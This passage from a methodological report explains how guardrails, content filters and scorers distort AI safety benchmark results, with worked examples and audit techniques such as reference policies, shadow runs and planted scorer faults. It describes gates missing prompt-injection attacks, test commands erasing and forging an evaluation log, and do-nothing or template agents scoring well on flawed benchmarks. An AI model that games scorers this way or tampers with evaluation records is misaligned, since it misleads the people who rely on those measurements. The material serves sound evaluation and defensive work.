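For a claim about the model, the right scoring rule depends on where the filter sits. If the filter reads the model's answers and blocks only harmful ones, the model gave 70 harmful answers, so its own refusal rate is 30% and the filter missed 20 of the 70. If the filter reads the prompts, the model never saw the 50 that the filter blocked. The model refused 60% of the other 50, but these may have been less blatant. Its refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Publishing the three counts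 lets readers apply the rule that fits their question. A later section gives a fuller table of results to publish.

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, report enough to make this calculation for a real system. They sent five systems 480 prompts that sought dangerous biomedical detail, and stated beforehand that they were testing deployed systems, including safeguards. The provider blocked 93 of the prompts to GPT-5.6-Sol, and the system answered 103 others in detail. Its disclosure rate is 21.5% if the blocked prompts count as safe, or 26.6% if they are excluded. If the model would have given details in all 93 blocked cases, its rate would be 40.8%, higher than the 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-5.6-Sol as deployed disclosed less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they don't settle which underlying model discloses less.

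The counting rule can also affect how readers explain a finding. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks. In each task, something in the scene makes an innocent instruction dangerous, such as a curtain hanging above a candle the model is told to light. Each task ran in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Models took an unsafe action in 14% of hazardous episodes in chat and 47% with the arm, and the increase occurred only in the three open-weight models.

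Alt counts answers that a provider's filter blocked as refusals. In the settings that call for a single answer, a filter blocked the first answer of one closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 32 episodes, 27 of which involved mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid. In the settings where the model controls the robot step by step, a filter ended at least one of the model's turns in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes. Alt suggests that broader safety training may explain why the closed models held steady. The filter may also have helped Claude Fable 5.2 hold steady, though probably not much, because it acted in only two of the eleven tasks in the step-by-step settings.

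SayDo also includes harmless versions of the tasks, where a refusal counts as unfinished work, so that a very cautious system doesn't look ideal. In the step-by-step settings, every model either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

Recording the source of each refusal takes little effort. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with both text and images, distinguishes requests the system blocks from requests the model declines in its own words. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which compares models' behaviour with the safety rules they state for themselves, counts a filter block as a refusal but flags it. The flag is important because a block is poor evidence that a model follows its own rules.

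In capability tests, a blocked attempt usually lowers the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts, including those stopped by a content filter, as failures in the main score of a hacking benchmark, and reports the refusal rate alongside it. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides its questions in stories, a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, some of which were among the hardest in the set. A leaderboard that scored the blocks as wrong answers would rank a strong model near the bottom, while a safety benchmark that counted them as refusals would make it look almost perfectly safe.

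### When the filter blocks the judge

A filter can also stop the language model that does the scoring. The *safety_refusal* test in DataRobot's evaluation library uses a language model to judge whether an agent declined harmful requests. A content filter on the gateway can reject some of the adversarial prompts. DataRobot treats this as a failure of the judge and marks the case inconclusive instead of giving the agent a zero.

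Leaving inconclusive cases out of the average is fairer to the agent than scoring them as zero, but these cases are not a random sample. A filter is more likely to stop a judge from reading a transcript full of dangerous instructions than one that contains a polite refusal, so the average can omit the agent's worst behaviour.

Alt ran into the same kind of block when using a second model to check some labels on reasoning traces. That model returned no label for 1,779 traces, all but 8 of them because of its provider's filter. Alt left the unlabelled traces out of that model's results. The omission affected only a check on whether models suspected they were being tested.

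Zhao and Lin's results are slight evidence of the bias. Their language-model judge, which they used only for secondary measures, returned no usable verdict on six runs with forbidden requests, either because its output was unreadable or because the provider refused the request. The safety score comes from a program that checks what the agent did, and this program found harm in three of the six runs, compared with 12% of all runs with forbidden requests. Six runs are too few to establish a rate, but if the judge had been the only scorer, those three harmful runs would have had no verdict.

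## Testing an existing benchmark for the fault

An evaluator can find out whether a gate or a scorer determines a benchmark's result by changing one part of the set-up at a time and checking whether the score changes. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Tracing the result takes only the code and some logs, while planting faults requires editing the scorer.

Scoring faults are common enough to make testing for them worthwhile. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. Seven had flaws in how they judge a finished task, and seven in how they set the task up. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without resolving any tasks. Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but the same tests apply to safety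 benchmarks.

### Trace which component writes each field

A reviewer can test a benchmark for the fault by tracing the headline number back to the raw logs. For each field, the reviewer records which component produces it, what that component reads, and what else could change the field. If the gate's verdict appears in a field that is supposed to describe the model, the benchmark has the fault.

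*Guardrails as Infrastructure*, the study that compared five rule sets, measures safety as the share of planted unsafe calls that the rule set blocked, so the gate's decisions determine the numerator. Its task-success measure requires a run to finish without violating a rule, so a stricter rule set may lower success partly by definition. A third measure, the share of planted secrets detected, is 0.875 under all five rule sets. The paper says it used the same secret detector throughout, so this figure measures the detector rather than the rule sets.

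The source of a benchmark's inputs also needs checking. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a gate that checks an agent's commands before a computer runs them. One of its rules compares the files a command would touch with the files the agent declared in advance. For one round of tests, Jing filled in the declarations with file names extracted from the commands themselves. Every declaration therefore matched its command, the rule could never be triggered, and the round "with declarations" measured the same thing as the round without. A reader could have concluded from the scores alone that declarations make no difference, but Jing noticed the fault because he kept a record of where each set of cases came from and which rates it could be used to estimate.

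Sometimes the system under test can also write to the record. Jing's log file sat in a directory that the test commands could change. One command emptied the log and another added a forged row. Both worked when the gate was off, and the run lost the 47 rows it had already written. The check for side effects did not watch that directory, so it recorded the command as having done nothing.

### Run policies of known quality

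A reference policy is a short script whose correct score the evaluator knows beforehand. Four of them cover most cases:

- A policy that *always violates* carries out the harmful act in every hostile case and should get the worst possible safety score. It has to commit the harm in every form the benchmark claims to detect, because a script that leaks account numbers only in digits tests only the detection of digits.
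- A policy that *does nothing* should cause no harm and complete no work.
- A policy that *acts at random* can follow a fixed random draw, violating in half the hostile cases. Its score should fall about halfway between those of a policy that always violates and one that never does.
- A policy that *has the right answers* should get full marks for both safety and ordinary work. If it doesn't, a task is broken, the gate is blocking legitimate actions, or the scorer is rejecting valid answers.

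Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded 38% of the time on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, while an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 35% of the time. Some of the tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts an empty response to these tasks as a success, even though the agent hasn't looked up the booking and doesn't know the rules.

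It is unclear whether τ-bench's maintainers have corrected this, so it makes sense for anyone using the airline tasks to run an empty agent on their own copy. Chen's audit of τ-bench included a check that a run accomplishing nothing fails, and the check found no problem in a repaired copy of the airline scorer. That is hard to reconcile with the 38% unless the check covered only tasks that require a change to the database.

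In a pure safety test, a do-nothing policy is supposed to come top, which is one more reason to include harmless tasks.

Running a do-nothing policy also shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to improve the tests, documentation and general upkeep of real software projects. They scored the improvement on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means top marks on everything. When they submitted an empty change to ten projects, the median score was 0, but five of the ten scores differed from 0, with a standard deviation of 0.073. A difference of that size between two agents' scores may therefore be noise.

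The other reference policy added the same set of files to every project without reading any of the projects. It scored 0.272, higher than two of the ten agents did. In one project, its only test was a line that always passes. The scorer ran it and recorded a pass, although a separate code checker still reported 117 errors. Only two of the ten agents beat the better of two such templates on a clear majority of projects.

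When all the models do badly, the policy with the right answers can help show whether the benchmark is broken. In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) tested whether simple text classifiers could tell if a database user was permitted to run a query. The two cases in each of their 4,461 pairs had the same query and the same written permissions, but only one of the two users was allowed to run the query. Three classifiers, which saw different parts of each case, all scored exactly 50% on 1,856 test cases, which is chance level. A program that applied the permission rules got all 1,856 right, so the cases contained the information needed to answer. The classifiers tied because each approved every request.

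Shu and Lin needed this control because they had just altered the data. In an earlier version, a classifier that saw everything scored 99.19%, but one that saw only the request, and none of the permissions, scored 100% because the permitted user was always called User_1. Shu and Lin then shuffled the names within each case. Without the rule-applying program, the drop to 50% could have meant that the shuffling had destroyed the task. The program follows the same rules that produced the labels, so it shows only that someone who knows the rules can recover the labels, not that the labels are right.

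A useful fifth policy sees only part of the input, such as the sender's address in the inbox example. If it refuses every hostile message and no others, the address alone is enough to identify them, and a high score is weak evidence that a model understands the request.

### Switch the gate off in a sandbox

Without the gate, the harm will happen, so this test needs a copy of the environment with invented accounts and no outside connection. Everything else should stay the same. The next section explains how to pair the runs with and without the gate. If a large gap between policies appears only when the gate is off, the gate was hiding it.

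Jing ran 65 test commands this way. The gate was supposed to deny 57 of them and allow the other 8. He checked what each command had done by comparing snapshots of a set of decoy files taken before and after it ran, so the check did not depend on the gate's verdict.

| Set-up | Forbidden commands that took effect | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate off | 25 of 57 | 0 of 8 |
| AppArmor, an access control built into Linux | 8 of 57 | 0 of 8 |
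| Gate on, stopping only denied commands | 0 of 57 | 0 of 8 |
| Gate on, also stopping commands marked for human review | 0 of 57 | 8 of 8 |

The benchmark responds to the quality of the gate, since a partial defence gets a partial score. It also shows why an evaluator shouldn't count blocks as harm prevented. The gate blocked 57 commands, but 32 had no effect that the snapshots could detect even with the gate off. The command that emptied the log was presumably one of the 32, so the number of harmful commands was probably a little above 25.

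Each run has to start from a fresh copy of the environment. Jing's first run with the gate on showed an escape that the run without it had not, and on a separate set of 61 decisions that the gate had always got right, its correct answers dropped to 59. Both changes occurred because the run without the gate had deleted decoy files, and regenerating them had not fully restored the disk. Jing initially reported a defect in the gate. After a proper restoration, the escape disappeared and the gate again got all 61 decisions right.

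Removing a component sometimes changes the results very little, which is a good sign for the benchmark. Wu and colleagues test whether an agent has broken the software it was improving, and they leave the broken runs out of the average. They call these tests behaviour gates, but this report treats them as part of the scorer because they act on finished work. When Wu and colleagues removed the tests and scored every run, no agent's median moved by more than 0.021 and the ranking stayed the same, so the tests were not determining the order of the agents.

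### Replace the gate with one that always allows or always blocks

A gate that approves every call should give the same results as no gate. If it doesn't, the difference comes from the software around the gate, which may be delaying calls, rewriting them or adding messages that the model reads. A gate that blocks every call should reduce both harm and completed work to zero.

The more informative comparison is between these two dummies and the real gate. When the real gate scores the same as the one that always blocks, the benchmark gives no credit for letting harmless actions through. Jing's results show how easily this happens. Stopping the commands marked for human review blocked all eight harmless ones and prevented no additional harm. With only the 57 forbidden commands to go on, the two settings of the gate would have looked identical. (The gate had been reacting to comment lines and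 template text around the commands. Once Jing stripped these out, the stricter setting blocked no harmless commands.)

When the real gate scores the same as the one that always allows, either these cases never trigger its rules or nothing acts on its decisions. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* reports a result of this kind. Its laxest rule set enforces nothing, so it serves as the gate that always allows. The next stricter set checks that arguments have the right type, and the one after that also restricts which tools the agent may use.

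| Rule set | Planted violations blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed | Calls made per call needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 3.774 |
| Argument types | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 3.344 |
| Types and permitted tools | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 3.344 |

The study concludes that such checks are not enough to prevent misuse on this benchmark. The results are consistent with that, but they would be the same if the checks had never received a call that broke their rules. There is some reason to suspect this, because the study's specification for planted misuse includes calls with arguments of the wrong type, which a type check should reject, yet the type check blocked none of the violations that counted. It did have some effect, since the number of repeated calls fell. Adding the restriction on tools changed none of these figures, which is what one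 would expect if no planted call used a forbidden tool.

A log of how often each rule fired would settle whether the benchmark has the fault. It also helps to test every rule before the main run with one call it must deny and one it must allow.

### Plant known faults in the scorer

Programmers check a test suite by introducing a deliberate bug and seeing whether any test fails, a technique called *mutation testing*. An evaluator can do the same to a scorer, for example by replacing it with one that passes everything, or one that ignores attachments, and rescoring a set of saved runs. If the headline number and all the built-in checks stay the same, they were not testing the part of the scorer that the evaluator changed.

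Chen did this systematically, treating the scorer as the program under test. The τ-bench fault described in the opening section was hard to spot because the scorer's first verdict is correct. The scorer fingerprints the agent's database before resetting it to run the reference solution. The fault appears only when a program requests the score again, because the scorer then compares the reference solution with itself.

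Checking only the scorer's first verdict would not reveal the fault. In Chen's simplest demonstration, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check on the second reading. A do-nothing reference policy would therefore have exposed the problem. Computing the expected result in a separate copy of the database prevents it.

The replay that produced Chen's corrected totals seems trustworthy. It reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly and gave the same labels for the 137 runs that the fault could not have affected. The errors also went in only one direction, as 1,244 runs lost a pass and none gained one.

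Chen wrote eight checks. Five examine the state the scorer leaves behind, and three compare its result with a known answer. He then planted 21 versions of seven kinds of fault in the scorers for τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial set of tasks. The last column below shows how many planted faults no other check caught.

| Check | What must hold | Caught by this check alone |
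|---|---|---|
| No side effects | Scoring a run does not change the state being graded | 0 |
| Repeatability | Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | 0 |
| Order | The verdict does not depend on which run is scored first | 9 |
| Crashes | If the scorer fails midway, it restores the state and reports the error | 6 |
| End of session | The environment still holds what the agent left there | 0 |
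| Empty run | A run that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails | 15 |
| Reference solution | The reference solution passes | 0 |
| Alternative wording | An accepted variant of a required answer passes | 5 |

The empty run was the most valuable check and one of the easiest to write. Checking that the reference solution passes, which is probably what most developers think of first, caught nothing that the other checks missed. A check that caught no fault alone can still be useful, because several checks often caught the same fault. The end-of-session check, for example, detects the τ-bench fault, but so do others. Checks on the scorer's verdicts and checks on whether it alters the database are both necessary, because a scorer can pass one group and fail the other.

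In total, the checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed the scorer's behaviour, and they raised no false alarm on the repaired scorer. Another six faulty scorers were indistinguishable from the original on Chen's probes. Including them, the checks caught 56 of 63. The three misses, one in each set of tasks, were all the same fault, in which the scorer suppresses its own error. The crash check then finds no crash and records "not applicable", so evaluators should treat that result as unresolved, not as a pass.

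These rates apply only to faults that Chen thought of and built, so they don't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark from other developers. The method needs a scorer that can be called separately and an environment that can be recreated and fingerprinted, which some benchmarks don't provide.

Planted faults can also show what a gate's test cases miss. Jing made 50 deliberate changes to his gate's code, and his test cases caught 46. Three of the four missed changes revealed gaps in the cases. For instance, no case declared a file path that ran through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), so a change in how the gate handled such paths went unnoticed. The result also depended on which files were present at the time. Deleting one decoy file raised the share of changes caught from 92% to 94%.

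Wu and colleagues show how unchecked tests can affect a headline result. They planted bugs in the software projects and recorded whether the behaviour tests detected them.

| Behaviour tests | Projects | Share of agents' runs recorded as breaking the software |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the planted bug | 24 | 13% |
| Missed it | 27 | 8% |
| Ran, but could hardly distinguish anything | 3 | 0% |

Another six projects had no usable tests. Agents appeared safer on projects with weaker tests. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that weak tests miss breakages. That is the most likely explanation, but the three groups contain different projects, and the 0% comes from only three projects. Median improvement scores differed by just 0.06 between the groups, so readers could not have told from the leaderboard that the tests differed so much.

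### A worked example with 200 messages

Suppose a vendor reports zero leaks for its inbox assistant. The benchmark has 200 messages, 100 that ask for bank details and 100 ordinary ones. As in the opening section, a mail filter is both the gate and the scorer, and it recognises account numbers only when they are written in digits.

The figures in this example are invented. The evaluator writes four scripts. The first leaks in all 100 hostile cases, half the time in digits and half in words. The second leaks in 50 hostile cases chosen at random, with the same split. The third does nothing. The fourth refuses every hostile request. The first, second and fourth scripts all send the same correct replies to the ordinary mail. The evaluator also asks the clerk to check the sent mail.

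| Policy | Leaks: gate on, filter scores | Leaks: gate off, filter scores | Leaks: gate on, clerk scores | Leaks: gate off, clerk scores | Ordinary mail answered, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 0 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 86 |
| Always leaks | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 97 |
| Leaks at random | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 97 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

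The first column of results contains the vendor's zero and four other zeros. A model that leaks every time gets the same score as one that never leaks, so the vendor's zero is not evidence of how often its model leaks.

With the gate switched off, the policies get different scores, which shows that the gate was hiding the difference. But the script that always leaks should now score 100, and the filter finds only 50, so the scorer also misses leaks. An evaluator who stopped here would report 24 leaks for the vendor's model instead of 30.

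In the clerk's counts, the model tries to leak in 30 of 100 hostile cases (95% interval: about 22% to 40%), and 6 of those leaks get past the filter. The filter's miss rate for this model is therefore 6 in 30. The 50 in 100 from the script that always leaks would be the wrong rate to use, because the evaluator chose that proportion when writing the script.

The last column shows a smaller problem. The policy with the right answers completes only 97 of the 100 ordinary tasks, so the filter is blocking three legitimate replies. The filter may also have caused some of the model's 14 failures on ordinary mail.

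### From the pattern to the diagnosis

The table lists the patterns an evaluator is most likely to see. Several can occur together, as they did with the 200 messages.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All policies tie with the gate on and separate with it off | The gate decides the score | Measure the policy without the gate's intervention |
| The policy that always violates scores well even with the gate off, and a person finds harm in its runs | The scorer misses the harm | Plant faults in the scorer and score a sample by hand |
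| The policy that always violates scores well with the gate off, and a person finds no harm | The tasks make the harm impossible, or something else is blocking it | Check the tools and look for a second guardrail |
| The policy with the right answers loses marks | Broken tasks, false blocks or a scorer that rejects valid answers | Read each failure |
| The policy that does nothing matches or beats the model | The score rewards inactivity | Add harmless tasks and report them separately |
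| A policy that sees only part of the input does very well | The cases contain a giveaway | Remove it, then rerun the policy with the right answers |
| The real gate scores the same as one that always blocks | The benchmark doesn't count blocked harmless work | Add harmless cases |
| The real gate scores the same as one that always allows | Its rules never fire, or nothing acts on its verdicts | Log each rule and give it a call it must deny |
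| A scorer with a planted fault gives the same results | The cases don't test that part of the scorer | Add cases that do |
| The reference policies score as expected, but the models tie | The models are alike, the items are too easy or too hard, or there are too few cases | Look for the other causes of ties described below |

The order of the tests matters for the second and third rows. Both begin with a policy that should fail but doesn't, and only inspecting what happened in the environment can distinguish them.

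### Equal scores with other causes

Two models can tie on a benchmark whose gate and scorer are both sound. If the items are too easy, both models will score close to the policy that has the right answers and far above the policy that always violates. Harder items should then separate the models, unless they are equally good. The classifiers in *Governed Deduction* had the opposite problem, a task too hard for every model tested.

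Too few cases can also produce a tie (see the section on equal scores). Wu and colleagues estimate that a test on their 22 public projects can reliably detect a difference between two agents only if it is about 0.19 or larger. Many neighbours in their ranking are separated by less than that. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 110 paired observations.

The rule for leaving out runs can create a tie by itself. Two of the agents Wu and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, share first place with a mean improvement of exactly 0.5760. That average omits runs in which the agent broke the software, which Kimi-K3 did in one of 22 projects and GLM-5.3-Flash did in five. If a broken project counts as zero improvement, the scores become 0.550 and 0.445. The difference in breakages could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.19), so it doesn't prove that Kimi-K3 is more reliable.

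The answer format is harder to rule out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions as multiple-choice and as open questions. On 60 items from BBQ, a test of social bias, the format visibly changed the gap between models.

| | Lowest model | Highest model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, multiple choice | 90.0% | 96.7% | 6.7 points |
| BBQ, open questions | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 points |
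| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 15.0% | 57.1% | 42.1 points |
| Sycophancy, open questions | 29.3% | 75.0% | 45.7 points |

An evaluator who had only the open BBQ questions would probably call the models equally unbiased, but all five scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for them to differ. Each model also gave only 120 answers per format, so the whole spread was eight answers in one format and three in the other.

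Gringras cannot say how much of the change comes from the format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. A check of 30 open BBQ answers found none that the judge had passed too leniently, which is mildly reassuring. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring method, an evaluator would need to score both formats the same way, at least for a sample.

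Changing the format doesn't always shrink the gap. On the questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gap stayed about the same, but the models' ranking changed. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the open questions.

The software around a model can change a question's format without anyone noticing. In Gringras's main experiment, one setup split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls of the model and combined the answers. The measured safety score fell by 7.3 points across the four benchmarks. Gringras logged the text the calls received and found that half of the original questions contained multiple-choice options, but only 8 of the 423 parts did. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, and none of it for Llama 4 Maverick. Finding this kind of problem requires a log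 of the exact text each model received, because the benchmark's own files still show a multiple-choice question.

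## Measuring the policy behind the guardrail

If a gate decides a benchmark's score, an evaluator still needs to measure the policy separately. There are four ways to do this, and they differ mainly in what the gate does during the test.

| Design | What happens in a run | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal log | The gate works as usual, and software records each proposal first | How often the policy tries to do harm | Labelling the proposals | Blocked proposals have no outcome, and later ones react to the blocks |
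| Shadow run | The gate records its verdict but lets everything through | The policy's harm, and the gate's misses and false blocks on the same actions | A sandbox, because the harm happens | It doesn't show how the policy reacts to a block |
| Gate-off run | The evaluator removes the gate, and a separate scorer checks the outcome | The policy's own harm rate | A sandbox, restored before every run | It doesn't show how the policy and the gate behave together |
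| Full crossing | Every policy runs with every gate and with none | Each gate's effect on each policy | The number of runs multiplies | Behind a good gate, harm is too rare to compare policies cheaply |

### Logging what the policy proposes

A proposal log doesn't require a sandbox, so a company can keep one on a live system. The log can add a lot of information to a headline number, as it did for the 0% scores in Yu and colleagues' gated banking runs.

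Measuring a gate's accuracy on individual calls requires knowing which calls are harmful, but many benchmarks judge only the finished run. Shawn Ray faced this problem in *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), which tests gates on AgentDojo. Ray logged each proposed call with the messages before it and the gate's verdict, but AgentDojo checks only whether the attack succeeded in the run as a whole. Many calls in successful attacks were ordinary steps, such as looking something up, so it would have been wrong to label them all harmful. Ray therefore did not use these logs to measure the gate's accuracy call by call.

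The gate also affects what goes into the log. Until the first block, a gated run proceeds as an ungated one would, provided that the gate adds no delays or messages. After that, the policy is reacting to the gate. If one policy gives up when blocked and another tries the same call five more times, a raw count of harmful proposals would make the second look six times as bad, even though both behaved the same way until the block.

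To avoid this, an evaluator can count tasks instead of calls, including a task only if a harmful proposal comes no later than the first block. This gives a lower bound on the share of tasks in which the policy would propose harm without a gate. It is only a lower bound because a mistaken early block can cut off a run that would have turned harmful later. If the gate blocks most calls, the bound will be too low to be useful.

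### The outcome nobody sees

A log shows what the policy tried to do, but not what would have happened if the gate had allowed it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the *selective labels problem*. In one of their examples, a judge at a bail hearing decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only released defendants can miss their court date, so the court records contain no outcome for the people the judge jailed. A researcher also can't assume that they would have behaved like the people the judge released, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file.

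A gate creates the same gap, because the calls it blocks have no outcome. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 tool calls. The gate blocks 100 and allows 900, of which 9 cause harm. The gate's error rates depend almost entirely on what the 100 blocked calls would have done.

| If the blocked calls would have caused harm in | Harmful calls in total | Gate's miss rate | Gate's false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
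| 0 of 100 | 9 | 100% | 10.1% |
| 60 of 100 | 69 | 13% | 4.3% |
| 100 of 100 | 109 | 8% | 0% |

The log is consistent with all three rows, which describe a useless gate, a fair one and a good one, so the policy's own rate of harmful calls could be from 0.9% to 10.9%. Vendors who report the number of "attacks blocked" implicitly assume the last row, and Jing's experiment showed how wrong that assumption can be.

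Evaluators of AI agents have two advantages over researchers who study bail. A gate is software, so evaluators can record everything it took into account. They can also carry out a blocked action in a copy of the environment and see what happens, while bail researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If there are too many blocked actions to replay, evaluators can replay a random sample. The sample has to be random because the most alarming blocked actions are probably also the most harmful, and replaying only those would make the gate look more accurate than it is.

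Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases reach the judges more or less at random, a researcher can take the most lenient judge's cases, for which most outcomes are known, and work out what would have happened under a stricter rule. An evaluator can likewise run the most lenient gate and then apply the stricter gates' verdicts to its records.

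Both methods show the effect of a single action but not what the policy would have done next. This omission matters much more for an agent that takes twenty steps than for a chatbot that gives one answer.

### Shadow runs and a guardrail that defines its own violations

In a shadow run, every action goes ahead, so every outcome is visible. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used this design to study *symbolic guardrails*, rules written as ordinary program code, such as a check that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. They tested agents on airline bookings (tau2-bench), a car's voice assistant (CAR-bench) and medical records (MedAgentBench). In the runs without protection, the guardrail recorded each call it would have rejected but let it through.

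Some rules needed information that the original tools didn't ask for. The tool that cancels a ticket takes only the ticket number, but the ownership rule also needs the customer's ID. Adding an ID field to the tool might have reminded the model to check who owned the ticket, which would have changed the behaviour under test. Hong and colleagues solved this with a replay:

1. When the agent calls the original tool, the software pauses and returns to the moment before the call.
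2. It offers the model the same tool with the extra field.
3. If the model makes the same call and fills in the field, the guardrail checks that version. If the model changes the call, the software tries up to five times and then records the result as unknown.
4. The run continues from the original call, as if the replay had never happened.

A run counts as unsafe if the model can't supply the missing information. This rule is strict, because the ticket may well belong to the customer, in which case the agent was careless but did no harm.

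| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, guardrail only recording | Unknown | Task success without guardrail | Task success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| tau2-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 10% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | none | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.3% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | 4% | not measured | not measured |

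Hong and colleagues also report 0% violations in every test with the guardrail switched on. They define a violation as a call that the guardrail would reject, so the zero is, as they say, true "by construction" and was not measured. They report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that adds nothing, because one of the two numbers being compared had to be zero.

The result would also be zero if the guardrail's code had a mistake, and the zero covers only the rules that the guardrail contains. For MedAgentBench, the guardrail enforced 23 of the 57 requirements that applied to the agent. CAR-bench has a separate score for following the rules, based partly on a language model's judgments, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the guardrail on. Unlike the zero, this score is a measured result, though the missing 0.03 could be violations that the guardrail can't detect or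 mistakes by the judge.

The violation rates from the shadow runs are more useful. The guardrail had not removed anything from those runs, so its rules could measure violations. The same rules gave rates of 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5. Even if all the unknown runs contained violations, GPT-5's rate would be 30%. The comparison could still mislead if one model broke the rules mostly in ways the guardrail can't detect, such as spelling out account numbers in words. A separate scorer on a sample of the runs would reveal this.

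### Why ungated logs are not enough

A shadow run or a gate-off run measures the policy. When the policy makes only one decision, the same log also gives the whole system's harm rate, which is the harm that remains after deleting every action the gate would have blocked. This method can fail when the policy takes several steps, because its next action may depend on whether the gate blocked the previous one.

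Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that take two steps each (Proposition 2). A judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can't separate good actions from bad ones. The numbers here are illustrative, since the proof holds for any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

- In both systems, the first action breaks the rules with a probability of 30%.
- If the gate allows the first action, the second action is always harmless in both systems.
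- If the gate blocks the first action, the second action is still harmless in system A. In system B, it breaks the rules half the time.

Without a gate, the two systems produce identical logs, and the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose the operator will accept no violations. The gate then has to block the first action in both systems, although that action is harmless 70% of the time. In system A it can let the second action through, so it blocks an average of 0.7 harmless actions per run. In system B it has to block the second action as well, which adds 0.5 and brings the average to 1.2.

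Corollary 2 follows because any method that uses only ungated logs and the judge's scores gets the same input from both systems. It must therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. More ungated logs don't help, so an evaluator needs either runs with the gate on or a good reason to believe that the policy doesn't react to blocks.

The proof shows what could happen, but not how often it does. Another of Ray's constructed examples illustrates how large the effect could be. After a block, the judge always gives the second proposal the same low score. The real chance of a violation is 60% if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% if it had a low one. To keep the share of unsafe runs at 5%, a gate that uses the earlier score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, while a gate that applies one fixed threshold has to block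 1.14.

Ray's experiments also suggest that a judge's accuracy on a fixed list is a poor guide to its effect in use. He had 23 judges rate the same 132 AgentDojo instructions, and none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B. He then used Gemma as a gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks and tried three thresholds. At the strictest, Gemma blocked 35% of the agent's calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144, which could easily be chance, and task success fell from 41% to 33%. Neither of the other two thresholds reduced attacks significantly, though one he didn't try might have done better.

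### Pairing runs with and without the gate

Running a policy and a gate together shows directly how they interact. Ray did this with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 949 combinations of task and attack. A second language model scored the risk of each call the agent proposed, and the gate dropped calls that scored above a threshold.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
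| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge removed nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of everything the agent tried. Much of this blocking was pointless. In the 560 office-work cases, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of the calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The thresholds differ, so the table doesn't show that a smaller judge makes a better gate.

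Totals like these can hide changes in both directions. A *paired rerun* reveals them by matching each gated run with an ungated run of the same task and attack, using the same starting state, model version and settings. Each pair falls into one of four groups. Ray reran the 389 cases from the three task sets in which attacks sometimes worked.

| Result for the pair | 3B gate | 7B gate |
|---|---|---|
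| Attack succeeds only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
| Attack succeeds only with the gate | 5 | 22 |
| Attack succeeds both times | 4 | 9 |
| Attack fails both times | 346 | 329 |

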